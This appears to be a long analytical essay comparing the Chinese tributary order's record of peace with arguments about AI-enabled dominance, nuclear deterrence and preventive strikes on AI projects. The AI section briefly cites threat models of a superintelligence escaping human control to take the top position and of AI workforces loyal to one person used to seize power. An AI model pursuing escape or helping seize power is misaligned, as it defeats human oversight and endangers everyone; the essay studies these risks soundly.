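A foreign king joined the order through investiture, in which the emperor recognised him as his country's lawful ruler. The king acknowledged the emperor as his superior and sent tribute missions, which took gifts to the Chinese capital and brought others home. Kang, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *War, Rebellion, and Intervention under Hierarchy*, count 74 Vietnamese missions under the Ming, or one every 3.7 years, and 42 between 1644 and 1839. A mission could include hundreds of people and typically spent six months in Beijing, so it was also a chance to gather news and do business. Higher-ranked countries could send missions more often and had better trading privileges, and Vietnam ranked highest in Southeast Asia.

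Trade gave rulers a practical reason to accept a low rank. For most of its first two centuries, the Ming court banned private trade overseas and let foreigners trade legally only through tribute missions. Hui (2017), in *East Asia's Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective*, recounts that the Japanese shogun Ashikaga Yoshimitsu wanted this trade to pay for his power struggles at home, so he signed himself "subject, the king of Japan" in 1401. Later Japanese elites denounced him for it. The Qing allowed private trade by sea from 1684, and Chinese merchants sailed regularly to Nagasaki although Japan paid no tribute.

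Investiture also helped kings against rivals at home. ChinaFile's *China's Hegemony*, a summary of a book by the political scientist Ji-Young Lee, explains that neighbouring rulers accepted, defied or challenged Chinese leadership depending on how they hoped to win legitimacy among their own people. In return for deference, the emperor mostly left them alone. Korean and Vietnamese kings chose their own ministers and raised their own taxes and armies, and Vietnam's rulers called themselves emperors except when writing to China.

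### Kang's count of wars

The political scientist David Kang made the best-known case that the order kept the peace in *East Asia before the West* (2010). He counts only two large wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841. He argues that these states seldom fought because they agreed on who ranked where, based on shared Confucian ideas about the duties that unequal people owe each other. China did not exploit the states that accepted its rank, and they did not ally against it.

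Kang acknowledges that China was not peaceful towards everyone. In the Association for Asian Studies' *East Asian International Relations Peaceful and Stable for Centuries*, he contrasts borders with frontiers. China and Vietnam first agreed on a border in 1079 and confirmed essentially the same line in 1999. To the north and west, China faced a wide frontier zone that no government fully controlled, and it repeatedly fought the seminomadic peoples of the steppe there. Kang thinks these peoples resisted Confucian ideas and so never accepted the order as the four "Sinicized" states did.

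His result therefore depends on which peoples and wars he includes. The table follows the list in his book, as Hui reports it, and adds a war that she says he left out.

| Conflict | Kang's treatment |
|---|---|
| Ming occupation of Vietnam, 1407–28 | Counted |
| Japanese invasion of Korea, 1592–98 | Counted |
| Manchu conquest of China, 1618–44 | Excluded, because the Manchus were not yet a Sinicized state |
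| Manchu invasions of Korea, 1627 and 1637 | Excluded for the same reason |
| Conquest of Xinjiang, 1690–1757 | Excluded, because China's opponents were steppe peoples |
| Opium War with Britain, 1839–41 | Excluded, because Britain was an outside power |
| Qing expedition to Vietnam, 1788–89 | Not on the list |

Hui finds it odd to count the Manchus as nomads until they took Beijing and as Chinese afterwards. Even under that rule, the expedition of 1788 was a war between two Sinicized states, which brings the number of such wars to three. She agrees that three large wars in 474 years is still a low number.

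The rate of war among the four East Asian states was lower than Europe's for most of the same period, but not lower than in Europe's calmest years. If we count every year of the two wars Kang identifies, an average pair of the four states was at war about 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with Siverson and Ward's figure of less than 0.5 per cent for the major powers of 1816–1913. The long occupation of Vietnam accounts for most of the East Asian figure, and without it the two rates are about equal.

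Other comparisons make East Asia look more exceptional, partly because Europe had more states. Kelly (2010), in *Off to China 3 There Was a Confucian Peace after All*, found a single two-month war among Confucian states in 195 years, compared with 92 years of war in 151 for Christendom. If every pair of states has a 2 per cent chance of being at war in any year, four states (six pairs) will have at least one war under way in 11 per cent of years, and ten equally aggressive states (45 pairs) in 60 per cent. Kelly's figure for the Confucian states is far below 11 per cent, so the number of states explains only part of the gap.

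The choice of dates also affects how peaceful the order looks. Kelly's period begins in 1644, the year the Manchus took Beijing, and ends as the Opium War begins. *The Rise and Fall of the Confucian Long Peace* (Gigante, Stone and colleagues, 2025) covers 1598, when Japan left Korea, to 1894, when Japan and China went to war there. A period that starts as one great war ends and stops as another begins is almost bound to look peaceful. Even so, Gigante and colleagues describe relations among the Confucian states as often tenuous and based more on shared interests than on a sense of community.

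### The Ming occupation of Vietnam

In 1400 Hồ Quý Ly deposed the Vietnamese king, whose Trần dynasty China had invested. A member of the Trần family appealed to the Ming court, which sent an envoy and some troops to restore the old dynasty. Vietnamese forces ambushed the party just over the border and wiped it out. The Yongle emperor then sent 215,000 soldiers, who conquered the country in 1407. He made it a Chinese province. Lê Lợi, the leader of a later rebellion, used guerrilla tactics to cut off the Chinese garrisons and defeated a large relief army in 1427. After the Ming withdrew, Lê Lợi immediately offered tribute, and in 1431 the Ming recognised him as king.

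Kang and colleagues call the Ming occupation of Vietnam an anomaly and stress that it began with a request for help. But an appeal from a fallen dynasty is a common pretext for invasion, and Yongle chose to keep the country after he had removed the usurper. The first Ming emperor had named Vietnam among 15 states that his descendants should not invade, but his son Yongle invaded it within a decade of his father's death.

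To find out how much Vietnam's rulers feared China, Kang and colleagues coded 279 violent incidents between 1365 and 1789 from Vietnamese court annals. More than two-thirds were internal. Revolts occurred in 56 years and struggles over the throne in 64, while wars with other states occurred in 27 years according to the study's text and 39 according to one of its tables. The researchers also found few signs that Vietnam fortified its northern border or sought allies against China. The Chams, Vietnam's southern neighbours, asked China for protection against Vietnam instead of joining Vietnam against China. Waltz would expect Vietnam to balance against China, and this is good evidence that it did not.

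The data are weaker evidence that Vietnam had nothing to fear from China. Chinese government forces appear in them 47 times, more often than those of Champa and Laos combined, mostly because of the Chinese occupation. Officials compiled the annals in the nineteenth century for a dynasty that itself held Chinese investiture, so they may have played down quarrels with China. Kang and colleagues also say they cannot test whether the ranked relationship caused the peace, because the relationship lasted throughout the period and there is no time without it for comparison.

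A count of wars also misses threats that succeeded. In 1540 the Ming assembled 100,000 men on the border during a dispute over which of two dynasties should rule Vietnam. Mạc Đăng Dung, the leader of one dynasty, crossed the border bareheaded with 40 officials, crawled before the Chinese and gave up a little territory. China got its way without fighting, as Organski thought a preponderant state would, so the dataset on wars records 1540 as a year of peace.

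### Japan and the Manchus

In 1592 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had just united Japan after a century of civil war, invaded Korea with more than 160,000 troops. He meant to conquer China next. The Ming sent more than 100,000 soldiers to help the Koreans, and the Japanese left in 1598 after Hideyoshi's death.

This war partly supports Kang, because Japan, the attacker, was the state that had least accepted the Chinese-led hierarchy. It had sent no official tribute mission for four decades, and as early as 1382 a Japanese prince had written to the Ming that the world "does not belong to a single ruler." Hideyoshi was dissatisfied in Organski's sense, but Japan was nowhere near parity with China, with perhaps a tenth of its population.

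The peace that followed is harder for Kang to explain. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603, never resumed tribute to China, yet Japan fought neither China nor Korea again until the late nineteenth century. If the peace had depended on Japan accepting its rank, Japan's absence from the order should have endangered the peace. The shoguns had other reasons for restraint, including the failure of Hideyoshi's war and the need to control powerful lords at home. Even so, Japan attacked another Chinese tributary in 1609, when the lord of Satsuma conquered the small Ryukyu kingdom, which the Ming did not defend.

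The Manchus, a people from the north-east whose chiefs had held Ming titles, published a list of grievances in 1618 and began attacking the Ming. They invaded Korea twice, and after the second invasion they forced its king to pay them tribute. In 1644 Chinese rebels captured Beijing, and the last Ming emperor to rule there hanged himself. A Ming general then let the Manchu army through a pass at the Great Wall to fight the rebels, and the Manchus took the capital for themselves.

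The Manchu conquest of the Ming resembles a power transition in that a rising, dissatisfied power replaced the dominant state. But the Manchus had at most about a hundredth of the Ming empire's population, and they never reached parity by any measure that includes people or output. They won because they were well organised, recruited many Chinese troops and faced a dynasty that was already collapsing. The case counts against measuring power by resources alone. It also counts against the theory that states keep the peace when they accept their ranks, since the Manchus had belonged to the Ming system of titles before they attacked it.

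### How dynasties fell

In *Beyond Power Transitions*, Ma and Kang use 1,500 years of East Asian history to argue that dynasties fell mainly because of internal challenges, and that domestic dangers constrained great powers more than the relative rise and decline of other states did. They overstate when they say that power transition theory rests only on European examples, since Organski and Kugler included the Russo-Japanese War and Woosang Kim tested the theory on East Asia after 1860. But neither study examined the earlier centuries.

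Korea illustrates the claim well. In 1388 the Ming demanded territory in northern Korea, and the Korean court sent an army against them. Its commander, Yi Sŏnggye, decided that the war was hopeless, turned back and seized power. In 1392 he founded a dynasty that lasted until the twentieth century. In China, years of revolt brought down the Mongol Yuan dynasty in 1368.

The exceptions are large, however. The Jurchens, ancestors of the Manchus, founded a state called Jin in 1115. By 1125 they had destroyed the Liao, the leading power north of China, and in 1127 they captured the capital of the Song dynasty (960–1279) and took northern China. The Mongols conquered the rest of Song territory in 1279. Organski's school could fairly claim the rise of the Jin as a transition that led to war.

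Internal and external causes are also hard to separate. Hui points out that the Sui dynasty collapsed amid rebellions in the 610s after heavy levies of grain and labour for its wars in Korea. The Ming spent more than 7.8 million taels of silver, about two years' income, on defending Korea from Hideyoshi, and later raised taxes to fight the Manchus. A historian could classify the rebellions that followed as internal, though foreign wars helped cause them.

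Even if Ma and Kang are right about nearly every dynasty, their finding does not refute power transition theory, because Organski never claimed that every dominant state would be overtaken. If no neighbour came close to China's power for centuries, the period shows that overtakings were rare, not that they were safe. The finding is stronger evidence against the assumption that a leading state's greatest danger is always its strongest rival.

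### Chinese policy when China was weak

In *Harmony and War*, Yuan-kang Wang rejects the idea that Confucian culture restrained China. He found that Song and Ming leaders weighed their opponents' strength and used force when they had the advantage. In Columbia University Press' *Yuan-kang Wang Challenges The Myth of Chinese Exceptionalism*, he calls Chinese foreign policy "highly sensitive to its relative power."

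The Song court seems to have treated rank as a result of power, since it accepted equal or lower rank when it was weak. The dynasty attacked the Liao in 979 and 986 to recover territory around modern Beijing, and lost both times. In 1005 it agreed to send the Liao silver and silk every year and to treat their ruler as an equal. In the 1140s, after losing the north, the Song emperor accepted vassal status under the Jin. The peace of 1005 lasted more than a century between two states of roughly equal strength, which supports balance-of-power theory.

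The Ming emperor Yongle led five campaigns into Mongolia between 1410 and 1424. In 1449 the Mongols captured his great-grandson in battle, and the dynasty later relied increasingly on walls. Hui reports that Wang tracked Ming power using troop and horse numbers, grain output, budgets and rebellions, and concluded that military strength was lowest between 1549 and 1644. On this reading, military weakness can explain late Ming restraint towards Korea and Vietnam without an appeal to culture.

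The Mongol wars also raise doubts about how Kang divides the region. Mongol leaders sent tribute missions too, and a quarrel over the size and rewards of one mission preceded the battle of 1449, so tribute alone did not keep the peace. In 1571, after decades of raids, the Ming gave the Mongol leader Altan Khan a title and opened markets where his people could trade horses for Chinese goods. The raids on that part of the frontier largely stopped, although the Mongols had not adopted Confucianism.

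Some historians doubt that there was a single tributary system. Peter Perdue, a historian of the Qing, calls the idea a modern simplification. The Qing dealt with Korea and Vietnam through the ministry in charge of ritual and with Mongolia and Tibet through a separate office. They signed a treaty with Russia in 1689 on nearly equal terms. In *International Relations Discovers the Chinese Tribute System* (2011), a friendly review of Kang's book, the China historian Hansen quotes Kang's admission that he relied on other scholars' work instead of primary documents. Kang's later use of the Vietnamese annals partly answers that concern. Hui warns in *When Anti Eurocentrism Becomes Sinocentrism* that scholars trying to escape a European view of history may adopt the Chinese court's view instead.

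### Preponderance, belief or cost

Chinese preponderance explains why Korea and Vietnam did not try to conquer China, and why no commitment problem arose between either of them and China. Vietnam was never larger than a single Chinese province, so the balance between it and China shifted too little to give either a reason for preventive war. But preponderance does not explain why China held back. Kang thinks a shared belief in rank restrained it, and *Measuring War in Early Modern East Asia, 1368-1841* (Kang, Shaw and Fu 2016) also supports this view with Chinese and Korean sources. Hui thinks China was restrained by the difficulty of fighting far from home against people who could resist.

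Korea offers the best test of whether belief in the leader's right to lead kept the peace, because the strongest power changed from the Ming to the Manchu Qing. In 1636 the Manchus were clearly stronger than Korea, but the Korean court still regarded the Ming as the rightful centre of the world and refused to recognise the Manchu ruler as emperor. That belief led to war. After its defeat Korea paid tribute to the Qing for more than two centuries, while many Korean scholars privately dismissed the Manchus as barbarians and went on dating documents by the last Ming reign. King Hyojong planned an attack on the Qing in the 1650s but never launched it. The peace survived without sincere belief in the Qing's right to lead, which suggests that Qing power was the main reason it lasted.

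Kang proposed a test for the case of Vietnam. If China had wanted to conquer the country but could not, its officials should have debated invasion and its futility. Kang and colleagues report that later court discussions treated Vietnam as a normal neighbour. Hui replies that when the Ming withdrew in 1427, the emperor cited Vietnam's history as a burden to the Han dynasty, which had annexed it 1,500 years earlier. Courts do not usually debate plans that have already failed, so the later silence about invasion could mean either that officials did not want Vietnam or that they remembered the burden of holding it.

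Hui also compares Vietnam with neighbouring Yunnan. Chinese dynasties had ruled parts of both and lost them. The Mongols conquered Yunnan in 1253. The Ming later took it from them, sent in soldiers and settlers, and kept it, but Vietnam drove the Ming out. Yunnan's fate shows that the Ming would absorb a southern neighbour when they could. But Yunnan was less Confucian than Vietnam, so the comparison does not show whether Vietnam stayed independent because of its beliefs or because it was able to resist.

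Those two causes are unusually difficult to separate because Confucian government contributed to both. Hui notes that it gave Vietnam a central bureaucracy that could tax the country and raise a disciplined army. Vietnam's rulers adopted it most fully in the fifteenth century, just after they had defeated the Ming. The long peace that followed therefore began when both Kang and Hui would expect it to.

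Researchers could compare places that were equally hard for China to reach and hold but differed in whether they shared its ideas about rank. They could also look for years when conquest became easier without any change in a neighbour's deference, such as during a Vietnamese civil war, and check what the emperor did. In 1788 the Qing sent an army to restore Vietnam's Lê dynasty. It had 200,000 men according to the Vietnamese annals and 8,000 according to Chinese records. The rebel leader Nguyễn Huệ drove the army out, then promptly sent apologies and tribute, which the Qianlong emperor accepted.

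Lê Lợi had done the same in 1427. In both cases the winner asked for the lower rank, because he gave up little by doing so and it let the emperor stop fighting without admitting defeat. The most convincing reading is that power and cost set the limits of Chinese rule, while the shared language of rank helped both sides settle once they had found those limits.

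## Whether dominance through AI would bring stability

China, Britain and the United States each led other states that kept their own armies. Some writers think that artificial intelligence (AI) could give one actor a much larger lead than any of these had, which they call a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines this as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. Such a lead would most likely come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match people at most mental tasks, or from superintelligence, which would far surpass people.

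### A state, a company or an AI system

The historical theories are about states, and a state is still the most obvious candidate for dominance through AI. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying "America's goal must be to dominate the future", which includes being first in AI.

In the United States, companies seem most eager and able to build powerful AI. These companies have no armies and cannot levy taxes. Patell and Guest argue that the government might buy what it needs from them or become more closely entangled with them. In 2025 the Department of Defense made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of 200 million dollars. One company that did rule, the English East India Company, conquered much of India with its own troops, but the British government took over in 1858 after a revolt. A company that gained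 the powers of a state through AI might likewise lose them to a government.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warned in 2025 that the head of an AI project could build a workforce of AI systems loyal to one person and use it to seize power. The result would still be a state, though with new leadership, so power transition and hegemonic stability theories might still apply to its dealings with other countries.

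Power transition and hegemonic stability theories apply least well to an AI system acting for itself. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with hierarchy, but that a superintelligence that escaped human control might end up at the top instead. Hegemons have usually needed something from the states below them, such as trade, bases or troops. A machine that could run its own power stations and factories might need nothing from people, so the history of hegemons is a poor guide to how it would treat them.

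### The argument for a single decision-maker

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) gave the general argument for putting one actor in charge in *What is a Singleton?*. He defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control matters such as taxation and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. Bostrom thought a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually, because people have organised themselves in ever larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to states and international bodies.

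The main attraction of a singleton is that it could solve problems that independent states cannot. States that would all prefer to spend less on weapons keep arming because none trusts the others to stop. A singleton could order them all to stop and check that they had. It would also remove the commitment problem between states, because it could punish a rising state that broke a promise to a declining one, but nobody could punish the singleton for breaking its own promises.

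The argument that a singleton would bring stability is largely true by definition, because a ruler that rebels could overthrow would not be a singleton. Whether any real state, company or machine could become one is a separate question. Several Chinese dynasties had no equal among their neighbours for long periods, but rebels at home still helped to bring them down.

More recent writers have proposed a lasting lead for one country or group of countries. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the "free world" to prevail. He thought a lead of only a few months could be decisive if AI systems began to build better AI systems very quickly. Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), member states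 would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits widely, and together withhold essential inputs from states that stayed out.

### What the historical theories would require

Organski's followers should find a dominant state's growing lead reassuring. Suppose that AI raises the dominant state's growth to 10 per cent a year, while a rival with 60 per cent of its power grows by 5 per cent. After ten years the rival has 38 per cent of the dominant state's power. Power transition theory predicts calm because the rival is moving away from parity, but the same widening gap would alarm a balance-of-power theorist.

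The lead would also have to last. Gilpin expected leading states to decline because other states copy their techniques. Bostrom argues, however, that an actor with a decisive lead could use its technology to stop others from catching up, especially in fields that matter for its security. Britain, by contrast, could not have closed Germany's steelworks without a war. But software is easier to steal than a steelworks, and Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

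In Organski's theory, peace also depends on satisfaction, at least among the states strong enough to disrupt it. O'Keefe's coalition comes closest to meeting this condition, because its members would benefit from obeying the rules. States left outside would have a grievance much like Imperial Germany's. The shared benefits would not strictly be public goods either, because the coalition could withhold them and, as Snidal warned, force smaller states to contribute. A coalition that admitted latecomers on equal terms could more credibly claim to keep order for everyone.

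### Hegemony and the power to disarm everyone

States under a hegemon keep their own forces, so the hegemon has to consider how much they could hurt it. The bargaining model of two states disputing a territory worth 1 shows the difference this makes. The stronger state prefers war unless it gets a share at least equal to its probability of winning minus its losses from fighting. The weaker state can keep the rest. The figures below are invented.

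| The weaker state's position | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's loss from war | Most the weaker state can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal to the leader | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Much weaker, with its own army | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Much weaker, with nuclear weapons | 0.9 | 5 | 1 |
| Unable to resist at all | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A peaceful bargain exists in every row, even the one where the weaker state gets nothing, but the terms differ. Vietnam belonged roughly in the second row because it could not defeat China in China but could make occupation difficult enough that the Ming settled for tribute. A ruler able to disarm everyone would not need to settle. It might still uphold fair rules and supply public goods, out of conviction or because a prosperous world suited it, but no other state could make it do so. The evidence that hegemons kept the peace therefore comes from a different kind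 of relationship, one in which weaker states could still resist.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a related distinction between dominance below the nuclear level and a strategic monopoly. Dominance below the nuclear level would let a state win any contest that stayed short of nuclear war. That would be an extreme version of the American position after 1991, and it would leave the same room for small wars that Monteiro described. Only a strategic monopoly would put nuclear-armed states in the last row of the table.

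### Whether AI could overcome nuclear retaliation

According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a state seeking such a monopoly would have to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at the same time, without suffering unacceptable damage in return. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, so disarming China alone would leave Russia and the others armed.

People who think AI could make dominance possible mostly point to how quickly it could advance military technology. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines that the United States had acquired a finished intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. American leaders would have been strongly tempted to attack before the Soviets could spread out their forces. In reality, technology advanced slowly enough for each side to respond. If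 AI automated military research, a state might get years or decades ahead of its rivals before they could rebuild their forces.

In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if submarine detection advanced ten times faster. A submarine built to serve for 40 years would then face 40 years' worth of new detection methods in its first four. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) similarly argues that a large lead in AI could undo the mutual vulnerability that has restrained great powers since the late 1950s.

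In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, listed three ways to escape retaliation: destroy all of a rival's weapons, cut the communications its leaders would use to order a launch, or shoot down whatever it fires. She and her co-author Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, doubt that AI will make any of them reliable.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar hardly works through seawater, and a modern submarine's noise is faint compared with the ocean's. An AI system might combine sonar with measurements of magnetic fields and satellite images of wakes. But the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing just one could be fatal to the attacker.

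A disarming strike is unlikely to destroy a large arsenal completely unless each attack within it is almost certain to succeed. If a rival has 100 separate launchers and submarines, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. With a 99.9 per cent chance for each, it is still only about 90 per cent. These figures assume that failures are independent. If failures shared a cause, such as an error in the targeting software, the chance of complete success could be higher, but a failure might leave most of the arsenal intact.

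Fearon adds that nobody could rehearse such an attack. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that thousands of untested steps would have to work together the first time, so even a superintelligent system could not reliably estimate the odds. A threatened state could also disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, build decoys and move its launchers to randomly chosen locations. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, also stress that nuclear forces are dispersed and largely off the network, and warn against assuming that AGI would have godlike powers.

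Fearon thinks even perfect missile defence would not be enough, because a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities or send them by sea. Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. Fearon's best example is North Korea, which has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy but is very dangerous to invade because it has nuclear weapons. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which the side that cares more about the outcome may accept more risk.

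Patell and Guest also think it is far from clear that a decisive advantage is possible. They report that Coates, in a forthcoming manuscript, considers it unlikely even if only one country has powerful AI, because too many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once.

These doubts are persuasive about a quick, clean victory over Russia, China or the United States, but less so about timing. Most of the countermeasures take years to build, and Lalwani concedes that a very fast jump in AI could change the calculation. Periods of weakness do occur. For a time during the Cold War, the United States was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, although it never used that advantage to attack. The doubts also give little reassurance to the great majority of countries, which have no nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that AGI could make armies more effective at taking territory from them,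 though he guesses that it would favour defenders once several states had it. The leading state in AI might therefore dominate most of the world and still have to bargain with a few nuclear powers.

### How far anyone leads now

No developer has held the lead in AI for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the top model changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median time at the top of about seven weeks. In May 2026 it estimated that open models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by about four months. Britain, by contrast, kept its naval lead over Germany for the 16 years from the first Fleet Law in 1898 to the outbreak of the First World War in 1914.

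The seven-week figure somewhat understates how long a company or country can lead. The count of changes in the top model includes cases where a company replaces its own best model, and cases where one American company overtakes another and the United States stays ahead. Developers may also hold back models stronger than the ones they release.

A short lead could still matter if progress sped up. At ten times today's pace, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at the present rate. But the follower would speed up too, a few months later. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* rightly points out that reaching superintelligence a week earlier would not make a country supreme. Supremacy would depend on the gap in capabilities, and China would be unlikely to lose its independence if its systems were always nearly as good as America's.

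Having the best AI model does not by itself make a state the strongest. Fearon points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm has no military use until someone builds the factories, makes thousands of small production decisions and teaches an army to use it. Britain kept its naval lead after HMS *Dreadnought* because it ordered more ships than Germany, not because it built the first one. CINC does not count AI models, and a model raises GDP only as firms find profitable uses for it. Even a large lead in national power gives limited control over a nuclear state. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot dictate to Russia on matters Russian leaders consider vital.

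### Stability and domination

A world without war may still be a bad one to live in. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as being subject to another's arbitrary power, whether or not that power is used. By that definition, a state that could do nothing about its ruler's decisions would be dominated even if the ruler were kind. Statistics on war do not measure domination, just as they do not include Mạc Đăng Dung's submission to China in 1540.

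A government that used AI to dominate others could start with its own citizens. Governments have historically needed citizens as soldiers, workers and taxpayers, which gave citizens some power over them. A ruler with automated armies and factories would need citizens much less. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) lists the undermining of liberal democracy among the main dangers of a race to superintelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn of a totalitarian regime that nobody could overthrow. Fearon remarks that if AI really conferred godlike powers, racing for them would make little sense, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own leaders with them.

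Bostrom recognized that a bad singleton would be dangerous because it would have no rivals outside it. When one state among many adopts ruinous policies, others may overtake it, take in its emigrants, or offer its people an example to follow. But he also thought that a good singleton might deliberately preserve different societies within itself, and that a singleton that people set up in advance could share benefits more fairly than one that grew out of a single group's technological lead.

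Creating a dominant power by agreement is better than leaving dominance to whoever wins an AI race, but the agreement would be hard to enforce. Suppose all states handed their weapons to a world republic in return for a veto over its laws. Once the republic could disarm any state, the veto would last only as long as the republic's officials chose to respect it. The states would face the same commitment problem as a declining power that relies on a stronger rival's promises.

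The risk of tyranny is greater if a ruler can hold power permanently. If each new ruler has a 10 per cent chance of being a tyrant and every reign eventually ends, tyrants rule about a tenth of the time. But if good rulers retire while a tyrant can use surveillance and automated police to stay in power forever, the chance that a tyrant is in charge by the tenth ruler is 65 per cent. A machine that never changed its aims would avoid the problem of succession, but the outcome would depend on whether its designers had chosen the right aims at the start.

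## Whether rivals would attack before one side gained dominance through AI

A rival might attack an AI project even if dominance through AI is impossible, because it would have to decide before anyone knew whether it was possible. A state that expects a competitor to gain a sudden and lasting lead faces a severe commitment problem, because nobody could enforce the competitor's promise to leave it alone. Such a state fears what Patell and Guest call "trampling", the use of AI to threaten another country's survival. Powell's condition for war is that power shifts by more than the two sides would save by staying at peace. A sudden lead through AI seems more likely to meet this condition than decades of industrial growth.

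In an invented example, a state deciding whether to attack its rival would lose 100 units if the rival came to dominate it, 150 in a nuclear war, and 5 from any attack it launched. The expected benefit of attacking is 100 multiplied by the chance that the rival would otherwise dominate and by the chance that the attack would prevent that.

| Attack | Chance that the rival would otherwise dominate | Chance that the attack prevents it | Chance of nuclear war | Expected benefit | Expected loss | Worth attacking? |
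|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the only key site of a state without nuclear weapons | 50% | 80% | 0% | 40 | 5 | Yes |
| Covert disruption of a nuclear power's project | 50% | 20% | 1% | 10 | 6.5 | Yes, narrowly |
| Open strikes on a nuclear power's data centres | 50% | 50% | 20% | 25 | 35 | No |
| The same strikes, with the rival's lead plain to see | 90% | 50% | 20% | 45 | 35 | Yes |

Open strikes become worthwhile once a state thinks its chance of being dominated is above 70 per cent. Whether rivals would attack therefore depends on whether they could foresee the other side's lead, would believe it meant domination, could stop it, and could survive retaliation.

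### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the threat of attack to deter states from seeking dominance through AI. They reason that a state building superintelligence threatens its rivals either way, since it could dominate them if it keeps control of the system and may endanger everyone if it loses control. They therefore expect rivals to disable any such project before it is finished, and governments that know this not to start one. They call this deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

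The means they discuss range from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. They doubt that a state could protect its project by putting it underground, because construction would take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data centre and rivals could interfere before it was finished.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the arrangement has to be maintained. They say governments should make clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals can tell a bid for superintelligence from ordinary commercial services. Their model is the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited missile defences to preserve their vulnerability to each other.

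Nuclear deterrence rests on a threat to retaliate after an attack that is hard to mistake, whereas deterring a rival from gaining dominance through AI requires a state to threaten to strike first, against a country that can retaliate, in response to research that advances a little every week. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which returns to a critique in Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), argues that this threat is not credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Their intelligence on each other's progress would also be too unreliable to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.

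These objections are strong against open attacks but weaker against covert ones, which need only cause delay. Yet covert interference is a poor deterrent, because a government that does not know who damaged its project, or whether anyone did, may try again. It may also hide its next project better, and in Debs and Monteiro's model, hidden programmes are the most likely to lead to war.

### A race that invites war

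Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, what people who want to race believe: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, rivals would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it.

Rivals might not attack if they did not grasp the importance of superintelligence, but then the United States would have no reason to race them. The United States could try to hide its progress, but the project's power use, supply chains and researchers would probably reveal it. Rivals might also hold back if they expected to win, but the race would then be too close to leave time for safety. Preventing rivals from stealing the results would give them more reason to attack, but if they could steal the results, they would keep pace and the race would gain the United States little.

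Many people describe such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

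The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone, which they set at 2 because they expect the winner to face war, loss of control of its AI, or the collapse of its own democracy. If winning alone were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent sure of its rival's restraint before holding back itself. If it were worth more than 10, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma. Governments that disagree about the dangers of superintelligence may therefore have different payoffs and be playing different games.

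Katzke and Futerman also show how a government could knowingly take a terrible risk. If the United States saw a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China would build one if it did not, and regarded both outcomes as equally bad, it would build one. An inspection agreement that cut the chance of China building one to 5 per cent would reverse the decision.

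In a war game about an AI race, the states that had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. This shows that the idea of attacking occurs readily to people who imagine themselves in that position, but it is weak evidence about what governments would do, because players do not have to risk real cities.

### What rivals could see and believe

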